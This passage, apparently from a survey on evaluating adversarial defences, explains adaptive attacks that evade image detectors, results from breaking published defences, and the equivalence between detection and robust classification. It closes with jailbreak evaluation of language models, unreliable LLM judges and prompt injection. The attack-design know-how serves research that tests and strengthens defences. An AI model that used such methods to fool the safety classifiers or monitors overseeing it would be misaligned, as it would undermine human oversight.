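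where the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. When it needs to avoid detection, L and g swap places. The result is at right angles to the other network's gradient, so a small step leaves that network's score almost unchanged.

In an example with two pixels, the direction that best fools the classifier is (1, 0), and the direction that most lowers the detector's score is (−0.8, 0.6).

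- If the detector's gradient is ten times as long, adding the two gives (1, 0) + (−8, 6) = (−7, 6). The step lowers the detector's score but moves the image away from the target label.
- A selective step in the direction (1, 0) moves the image towards the target label but raises the detector's score.
- The orthogonal step is (1, 0) − (−0.8) × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48). It still moves the image towards the target label, and to a first approximation it doesn't change the detector's score.

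If the two directions were exactly opposite, the orthogonal step would be zero and the attack would make no progress, but this is unlikely with thousands of pixel values.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken:

- The Honeypot defence trains the classifier to have deliberate weak points. Attacks tend to find these first, and the detector recognises the traces they leave.
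- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's internal signals.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
- The SPAM detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for messages hidden in pictures.

The SPAM tests used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded only if the classifier returned a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. The table shows success rates in percent. The last column uses a larger budget and whichever attack did better.

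| Detector | Highest success reported by developers | Selective, ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | Better attack, ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 92 |
| DLA | 13 | 83 | 37 | 87 |
| SID | 9 | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| SPAM | 3 | Not run | 99 | 62 |

At the larger budget and a false positive rate of 5%, at least one of the attacks succeeded every time against each detector. Even when the detectors were strict enough to reject half of all clean images, most attacks got through.

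Neither attack was always better. On DLA, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one, so an evaluator should run both. Honeypot's and DLA's developers confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. The SPAM result is weaker evidence about the published system, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. They also warn against applying their method blindly to new defences, since a different defence may need a different attack.

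*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes how a defender can respond by training the detector against an attacker that adapts to it, much as Metzen and colleagues did. After training, the detector still needs a separate test against an adaptive attacker.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most developers knew that they should run adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found stronger attacks on every one, including k-Winners-Take-All and the noise test of Roth and colleagues. "Nearly all" may be an overestimate, since they also report that three of the thirteen papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks.

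Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every case. The developers of twelve responded, and all agreed that the attacks worked.

The table shows five of the defences that don't use a detector. All the figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack | Main change |
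|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% | More and larger steps, restarts and a second kind of attack |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed a calculation that spoiled the gradients |
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 24% | Under 0.5% | Aimed at the point in feature space that represents each class |
| Low-precision ensemble (EMPIR) | 13.5% | 1.5% | Attacked the average of three networks' probabilities |
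| Random removal and repair of pixels (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% | Averaged gradients over many random removals |

The EMPIR developers used a perturbation budget of 0.1, while the new attack had only 0.031, so comparing the figures directly understates the improvement. None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests failed because of how the developers used existing tools.

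Complicated defences often had one part that mattered most. One system used three networks to work out how likely each label was, combined four scores and then rejected images with unusual probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores varied much between classes. On CIFAR-10 they made the image's features match those of a real image from another class, so everything the system calculated from those features looked normal too. This attack succeeded every time without targeting any of the scores directly.

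They also found that an attacker could fool the system on MNIST without any perturbation, by submitting the same image until it was mislabeled. The system used random numbers, and when they submitted the same clean digit repeatedly, it gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time.

Another detector protected speech recognition by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. An ordinary attack can make the full recording produce a chosen sentence while the first part alone produces something unrelated. The developers had tested an attack designed to fool both transcriptions, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise, which pointed to a fault in the attack.

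Tramèr and colleagues altered the recording so that the whole would be transcribed as the chosen sentence and the first part as the beginning of that sentence. They did not compare the first part with the current full transcript, because that transcript changes throughout the search. To handle a detector that cuts at a random point, they ran the attack for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording together. The attack always succeeded, with a median L∞ change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the same system without the detector.

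### Asymmetrical adversarial training

The most instructive case is asymmetrical adversarial training, whose developers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. It gives each class its own detector. The gibbon detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean images of gibbons and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has perturbed them so that the network classifies them as gibbons.

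The developers proposed two ways to use these detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier assigns a label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives it a low score. The generative version has no separate classifier. It returns the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks because it was simple and showed no signs of gradient masking. When its developers changed an image without limit to raise one detector's score, the result looked like a real member of that detector's class, as it does for other robust models. The developers had also designed an adaptive attack for the complete system.

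Tramèr and colleagues found only one flaw in the test, which was the attack's loss function. Against the integrated version, the attack first made the classifier choose a wrong label. It then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes, although only the detector for the chosen label can accept the image.

Suppose the classifier has labelled a perturbed image of a panda as a gibbon, and the system rejects an image if the detector for its predicted class scores below 0. The gibbon detector gives −2 and the truck detector gives 3. The attack tries to raise the truck score because it is the highest. Raising it from 3 to 6 improves the loss, but the system still rejects the image because the gibbon score is too low, so the attack wastes its budget, much as it would with a badly weighted sum.

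The new attack picks one wrong label t and keeps to it. If zᵢ is the classifier's logit for class i and hₜ is the score from the detector for t, the attack maximises

zₜ − (largest other z) until this margin reaches a small constant κ, and then hₜ.

The small margin κ keeps the classifier's label from flipping back too easily. Once the classifier gives the target label with that margin, making it more confident doesn't help the attack, because the system doesn't use confidence. If the margin falls below κ again, the attack goes back to optimizing against the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. With a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

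The loss for the generative version had a similar fault. It rewarded raising the highest score among the wrong classes, even if that score stayed below the true class's score. For example, if all ten scores rise by the same amount, the loss improves but the label stays the same. A targeted attack that first made the target's score the highest, and then raised it further, reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

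Neither result is zero, so a stronger attack might still exist. Tramèr and colleagues thought a large further drop was unlikely. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence and the attack were also simple, which made a missed error less likely. These are good reasons to think the estimates are close, but they are not proof.

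The case also shows that a reviewer may see few signs that an attack is flawed. The original attack had a sensible design and used the whole defence, and a reader could have found the mistake only by asking whether every increase in the loss brought the image closer to evading the defence. The developers could also have improved the defence. They trained the detectors for wrong classes to reject perturbed images but did not train the detector for the true class to keep accepting them. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training all the detectors on perturbed images might work better.

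### Can a program design the attack?

Adaptive testing takes an expert's time, and its result depends on how thorough the expert is. An automatic method would take less of that time and be easier to repeat. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate every defence comprehensively. Their informal "no-free-lunch" argument was that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The automated tool AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the others, including the detectors.

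Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They noticed that experts often build adaptive attacks from the same components, so they put these components into a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack. It searches over three kinds of choice:

- The attack algorithm and its settings, such as the number of steps and whether to average over random choices.
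- Changes that make a copy of the model easier to attack, such as removing a layer or approximating its gradient with BPDA.
- The loss, including losses that match the logits or features of a real image from another class.

The tool first tries the possible changes to the model with one standard attack and keeps the best version. It then tests many combinations of attack and loss on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats the comparison until one attack remains. The next search uses only the images on which this attack failed, so each attack added to the sequence targets images that the earlier ones missed. The tool checks the resulting adversarial images on the original model, because an image that fools the simplified copy might not fool the real defence.

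Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. For 10 models it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest its results were similar or slightly better. In one case, a weak attack got past a detector because it was weak, a flaw that a fixed set of strong attacks could have missed. But the tool can only combine components it has been given, and Yao and colleagues say that fully automated methods could not invent a truly new attack.

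Language models offered a way round this limit, since they can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well models do this. They searched about 612,000 research papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with published code. They could run the defences from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 working implementations. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. The benchmark also has 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have much cleaner code.

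The models worked as agents, meaning that they could run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Each agent had to complete four tasks in order:

1. Run the defence on an image and get its output.
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it gives usable gradients.
3. Attack it with a single FGSM step.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences, or 75%. On the 51 research implementations, it broke 6 by one count in the paper and 9 by another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 implementations, or about 21%, but it broke only 13 of the course defences. The gap between the course and research results suggests that messy code was a large part of the problem. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions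 that version didn't have.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running and obtained gradients for 22. It produced a working FGSM attack for 13 and a working iterative attack for 11. Many failures therefore happened before the agent had attacked anything. When the gradients pointed in a useless direction, it never worked out how to fix them, which is where an expert would start adapting the attack.

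The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. A defence with 80% clean accuracy would count as broken at 39% robust accuracy, even if an expert could reduce that to zero. A high score would therefore show that agents can find serious weaknesses, but not that they can measure robustness accurately. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so evaluators could afford to run many.

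These scores describe models from early 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working in a loop without human help devised new white-box attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods, so they too relied on components that people had designed. The experiment shows that agents can improve attacks on their own, but it targeted language models rather than image detectors and gave the agents a ready-made way to score each attempt.

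The no-free-lunch argument applies most clearly to a fixed attack such as AutoAttack. An agent that studies each new defence and writes an attack for it is much harder for a developer to anticipate. When the agent fails to break a defence, its attack needs the same checks as a human expert's, including a test with a planted adversarial example.

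## Checking a detection claim against the best robust classifiers

A reader can test some detection claims with simple arithmetic, without designing an adaptive attack. Suppose one team reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Another team reports 90% at 8/255 for a classifier with a detector, counting a rejected attack as a success for the defence. Most researchers would doubt the classifier without a detector, because as of 2021 the best one trained without extra data scored about 79% at 4/255. The detector is harder to judge because researchers have no long-standing detector to compare it with.

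Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that claiming a robust detector is equivalent to claiming a robust classifier, apart from the computation involved. Anyone who doubts the classifier claim therefore has about as much reason to doubt the detector claim.

### Robust accuracy with detection

The proof treats the classifier and its detector as a single function f, which returns either a class or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. For a random clean input x with true label y, its robust accuracy with detection at budget ε is

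P[ f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ].

The system must label a clean image of a panda "panda", and it must either label each permitted altered version "panda" or reject it. Without the first requirement, a system that rejected everything would score 100%. Ordinary robust accuracy is stricter because it requires f(x̂) = y for every permitted altered version, so a rejection counts as an error.

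For example, suppose a system labels 92 of 100 clean images correctly. For 20 of these, an attacker finds an altered version that the system accepts and mislabels. Robust accuracy with detection is 72%. If the attacker can also get the system to reject an altered version of another 30, ordinary robust accuracy is 42%.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has 75% robust accuracy with detection at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and has at least 75% robust accuracy at ε/2. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

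1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of x̂ for a point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, meaning that it labels x correctly and gives the same correct label to every point it accepts within ε of x. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most ε/2 away and the detector accepts x̂, then its label for x̂ is correct.

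If the detector rejects x̂, there must be an accepted point within the search area, because x itself is one. The search may find a different point x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also an accepted point within ε of x, and its label is correct. For instance, with a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move an image of a panda by 4/255 and the search can move it another 4/255. The result is never more than 8/255 from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts only images that it labels "panda".

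The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image for which the detector is robust at ε. It also gives every clean image the detector accepts the same label as the detector does, so its clean accuracy is at least as high.

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, have the same property. A simple code sends each bit three times, so only 000 and 111 are valid. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message, such as 011, and detects the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works if one bit flipped, but if two flips turned 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and perturbations to noise.

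### From a classifier to a detector

The converse is also true. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can search within ε/2 of each incoming image for a point with a different label, and reject the image if it finds one.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x to x̂, at most ε away, and the classifier is robust on x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. That includes the halfway point, so the label of x̂ is correct too.

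This detector rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a decision boundary, which lowers its clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy. The MeanSparse model, for example, has 93.6% clean accuracy and a measured robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. If those figures are exact, the converse gives a detector whose clean accuracy and robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 are both 75.28%. It rejects about 18% of clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that clean performance and robustness trade off against each other whatever algorithm chooses the inputs to reject.

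### The check

To check a published detector, a reader first needs its robust accuracy with detection. If the developers don't report it, the reader can often calculate a lower bound on what they claim:

claimed accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error).

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, and the clean error is the classifier's error rate on unperturbed images. The formula may count an image twice, such as one that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects, so the real claim may be stronger.

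The reader then halves the perturbation budget, keeps the same distance metric, and looks up the best robust accuracy of any known classifier at that setting. If the detector's figure is much higher, its developers have implicitly claimed a breakthrough in robust classification.

Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 and tested it with an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4.0, it missed at most 19% of adversarial images and flagged at most 20% of clean ones. Clean accuracy was 95%, so the claimed accuracy is at least

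1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%.

This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45.

Raghuram and colleagues made an even less plausible claim on MNIST: at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8, and a detector that accepts clean images would have to accept it. Their adaptive attack must have missed these easy solutions.

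### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best ones he had for comparison. The table shows the seven whose methods appear in earlier sections.

| Detector | Data | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
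| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Noise test (Roth) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Two opposite criteria (Hu) | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Nine of the 12 suspicious detectors exceeded the best classifier by more than ten points. The other three exceeded it by two to seven points, which is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Tramèr attributes the high claims mainly to testing with fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. He chose detectors partly because their developers had published usable error rates, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general.

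The noise test passed the check because its claimed 66% is below 79%, but an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to 0%. The check can catch a claim that is too high for any known classifier, but a detector that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### Whether newer classifiers change the results

An old detection claim may become more believable as classifiers improve. The MeanSparse records for robust accuracy are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Since a larger budget only helps the attacker, the best known accuracy on each dataset at larger budgets can be no higher than these records.

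The Mahalanobis detector's claim implies a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. Such a classifier would score at least 81% at 8/255, well above the record. Li and colleagues claimed 80% at 26/255, which implies 80% at 13/255 and therefore at least 80% at 8/255, also well above the record. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed 76% at 10/255, which implies at least 76% at 4/255.

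One ImageNet claim has become more plausible. Ma and Liu's results implied 68% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, when the best comparison model had 55%. The MeanSparse model has since reached 62.12% at 4/255, so it may well exceed 68% at 1/255.

These records are for L∞, so they can't be compared directly with the L2 claims of Miller and Raghuram. Classifiers would have needed to improve by about 45 points since 2021 to match those claims. The CIFAR-10 L∞ record at 8/255 rose by less than ten points between late 2020 and 2024, so the claims probably still exceed what any classifier can do.

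### Why a suspicious claim may still be true

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to run, because it may have to search an astronomical number of images within ε/2 of the input, and no known method can do this reliably. So only an attack that gets past the detector can refute the detection claim. A detector that fails the check may still be sound, if its developers have found a way to build a very robust but impractically slow classifier.

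A failed check is more suspicious if slow classifiers cannot be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can be, because the main obstacle to robustness seems to be a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The slow classifier uses the finished detector and does all its extra computation when it classifies an image, so it needs no more training data than the detector.

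Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task on which a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably more robust than any fixed model. But their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is to generate an answer, not to classify an image. For practical defences they cite Croce and colleagues (2022), who tested several that do extra computation on each input and found none more robust than fixed models.

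The theorem also helps determine which other results apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for certain tasks any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy, no matter how slow it is. The same limit must hold for detectors at twice the distance. (Tramèr's text gives half the distance, but his theorem implies twice.) Proofs that robust classifiers are computationally hard to find don't carry over, because a good detector guarantees only that a slow robust classifier exists.

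The theorem does not cover some detectors. It assumes that the system always gives the same image the same answer, but a stateful detector's answer depends on earlier queries. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which patch size does not. Suppose an attacker puts an 8-by-8 patch in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search then changes an 8-by-8 block in the bottom right corner. Covering both changes with a single patch would take one of width 32. The search could therefore reach an image far outside the detector's claimed limit, so the proof no longer holds.

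### Certified detectors

A certified score rests on a proof, so a weak attack can't inflate it. Interval bound propagation can provide such a proof by calculating lower and upper limits for each signal in the network. Suppose a network doubles one pixel value and subtracts another. If the attacker can move the first between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this for each layer until it has limits for the logits. The intervals are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a robust image.

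Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) built a certified detector by adding an "abstain" class a to the classifier. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write the condition for certifying an image, in terms of its logits z, as

min over x̂ of max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0 for every wrong class k.

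For every permitted perturbation, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as each wrong class. The attacker can then make the system abstain but not return a wrong label.

Tramèr compared the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020). The classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The converse then implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami's detector reached 37% at 8/255 and was fast enough to use. At 16/255 it reached 32%, while the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

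These close matches are consistent with detection being about as hard as classification at half the distance, but they involve only two methods. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because slow computation clearly can help certification. In principle, anyone can certify a robust classifier on an image by checking every permitted perturbation.

Certified detectors have improved a little since then. Baharlouei and colleagues used several abstain classes, because a single class may not catch every kind of adversarial image. At first the network assigned nearly all adversarial images to a few of these classes, so they changed the training to make it use all of them. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%, a small gain compared with the gaps in the survey.

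### What a reject option can still add

A reject option can be useful even if detection is as hard as the theorem suggests. The system does not have to reject every adversarial image. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models classify more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs correctly, and recommends rejecting the inputs that the model is likely to misclassify.

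Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that robust accuracy with detection never penalizes a model for rejecting a perturbed image. If a self-driving car rejects a speed limit sign because of a tiny change, a person may have to take over. CCAT, an older detector, scored 75.5% by this measure on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but for 99.3% of test images, it rejected some altered version within 0.02 of the original.

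They propose counting a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this gives robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary robust accuracy. They also generalise the converse, for problems with two classes. If a system rejects every image within δε of a classifier's decision boundary, its error rate is at most the classifier's robust error at a budget of

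max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε ).

Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. With ε = 8/255, α = ½ and δ = ¼, the budget is 6/255. A classifier that is robust at 6/255 can therefore become a system that labels images correctly after any change up to 4/255, and either labels them correctly or rejects them after any change up to 8/255.

Chen and colleagues built a practical version for CIFAR-10 that uses ten steps of PGD to search near each image for an input that the classifier labels differently. They set the search distance to about 1.4/255 so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. PGD can miss such an input even when one exists, so this version has no guarantee.

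In a test on 1,000 images with several adaptive attacks, the reject method's robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the best other reject method. At 16/255 the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. The result at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached, so the claim passes the check.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (*Two Heads are Better than One*, 2023) combined a reject option with transduction, which means training the classifier on the unlabeled test images before classifying them. Their system scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under an attack that repeatedly simulates this training. They applied Tramèr's check and noted that their result was below what they call the theoretical upper bound of 79%. That figure is only the best known result at 4/255, so a better classifier could raise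 it. The theorem also assumes a fixed system, whereas theirs changes with each batch of images, so the check is only a rough guide.

Their figures for rejection without transduction are inconsistent. Adversarially trained models with a reject option scored 63.4% in one comparison and 45.8% in another, although both used PGD with the same rejection-aware loss. An adversarially trained model without a reject option scored 44.8%, so rejection alone added either about 19 points or only one. Both 63.4% and 45.8% are below 79%, so the check can't show which is right.

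## Applying the tests to language models and image-text models

An image test starts with a labelled picture, a limit on how much each pixel value may change, and a model that stays the same throughout. A language model test may lack all three, because the model takes text, writes answers of any length, and often runs on a company's servers, where the company can change it without notice. Evaluators can still describe an attacker and search for failures, but they need other ways to limit the attack and recognise a failure.

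### Why pixel budgets don't work for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but there is no equally small step from one token to another. A small step along the gradient usually ends between tokens, so the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token passages.

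Even if an evaluator limits how many words the attacker may change, an edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares "This film is good" with two versions that each change one word. "This film is goodd" keeps the meaning, but "This film is bad" reverses it, so a classifier of film reviews ought to change its answer. The evaluator therefore has to check that the original label is still correct after an edit.

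Many tests of language models have no original input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image attackers have to stay near the original because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it hasn't been fooled. But a developer who wants a language model never to give instructions for making explosives wants this to hold for every input, so attackers may write whatever they like, and there is no starting point from which to measure a distance.

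### Stating a claim without a distance

The evaluator can instead list the kinds of attack that the claim covers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as

1 − sup Risk(a, f),

where f is the model and the supremum, or worst case, runs over every attack a in a stated family. Suppose risk means the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds, and the family has three attacks that succeed on 4%, 12% and 30% of requests. Robustness is then 70%. If somebody adds an attack that succeeds on 45%, it drops to 55%, although the model is the same. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same family.

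The 70% may also be too high. The evaluator should count a request as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, as in an image test, and the three attacks together might succeed on up to 46% of requests.

The family of allowed attacks also needs sensible limits. Rando and colleagues note that asking a model to repeat a harmful passage may produce harmful text without revealing a new weakness. Some researchers let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong. Anyone making a claim about a language model has to state whether the attacker may retrain it.

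Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that one of the most useful checks on an image attack doesn't work for language models. The check is to remove the perturbation limit, after which the attack must always succeed. Automated attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet they often fail even against undefended models, so the evaluator can't tell whether a failure means the model is robust or the search was poor.

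One proposed test is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, as with a planted adversarial example, and can check whether an attack finds it. Success is also easy to recognise, since the model either reveals the key or doesn't.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Most safety tests require someone to read the model's answers. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and reading thousands of answers is expensive, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge.

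*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four models with publicly available parameters and were obtained by five methods, ranging from direct requests to automated attacks. A fifth judge had classed all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

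People labelled only the answers that the fifth judge had flagged, which left out most plain refusals. Plain refusals are easier to judge, so accuracy across all answers would probably be higher, but the flagged answers are the ones that count as successful attacks.

Errors by the judge do the most damage when an attack collects many answers to each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 100 answers per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is

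1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Judging errors alone would make the attack appear to succeed on 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, collects up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that the attack worked. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

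Evaluators can sometimes choose a failure that they can detect without a judge. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether a model uses specific slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. Rando and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. If the instructions tell the model to send an email, the evaluator can check whether the model sent one.

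Software errors can also distort the results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models, corrects mistakes in how existing programs prepare text and generate answers. These corrections alone raised attack success rates by up to 28%.

### Is research on language-model attacks making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems that researchers have studied for a decade without solving. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They also say that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness.

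Much of the argument by Rando and colleagues concerns the search for attacks. For image classifiers, automated white-box attacks are stronger than anything a person could design by hand. For language models, they report that people still find worse failures than automated methods do. Test results therefore depend on who does the testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, as useful but dependent on skill and often not rigorous in practice. But automated search is improving, as the agents in the *Claudini* experiment showed.

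If an attack on a commercial model works in March and fails in May, the developer may have made the model more robust, or may only have added a filter that recognises that attack. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't repeat the March test if the old version is gone. Schwinn and colleagues ask companies to keep unchanged versions of their models available to researchers for guaranteed periods.

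Rando and colleagues also answer several objections to their argument:

- Researchers may be struggling because they have moved from artificial problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly. But for scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, as pixel budgets provided for images.
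- Preventing harmful answers might be easier than classifying images, because some answers are never acceptable in any context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to define what the model must never write.
- Several layers of protection may be enough in practice. They agree that such systems have protected users, but complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.
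- Newer models are harder to attack. They think this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

The last reply is convincing up to a point, because an average is weak evidence about the worst case. But the same weak attacks and unreliable judges make it hard to show that worst-case security has not improved. There is stronger evidence that researchers can't measure progress well than that they have made none.

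Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, but they also see an advantage for defenders. Detectors of image perturbations had to find tiny, meaningless changes, whereas a classifier that checks a language model's inputs and outputs can use the meaning of the text. Such classifiers have done well in tests, but Rando and colleagues warn that an output classifier can get a nearly perfect score if it resembles the judge, because both miss the same harmful answers.

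### Perplexity filters

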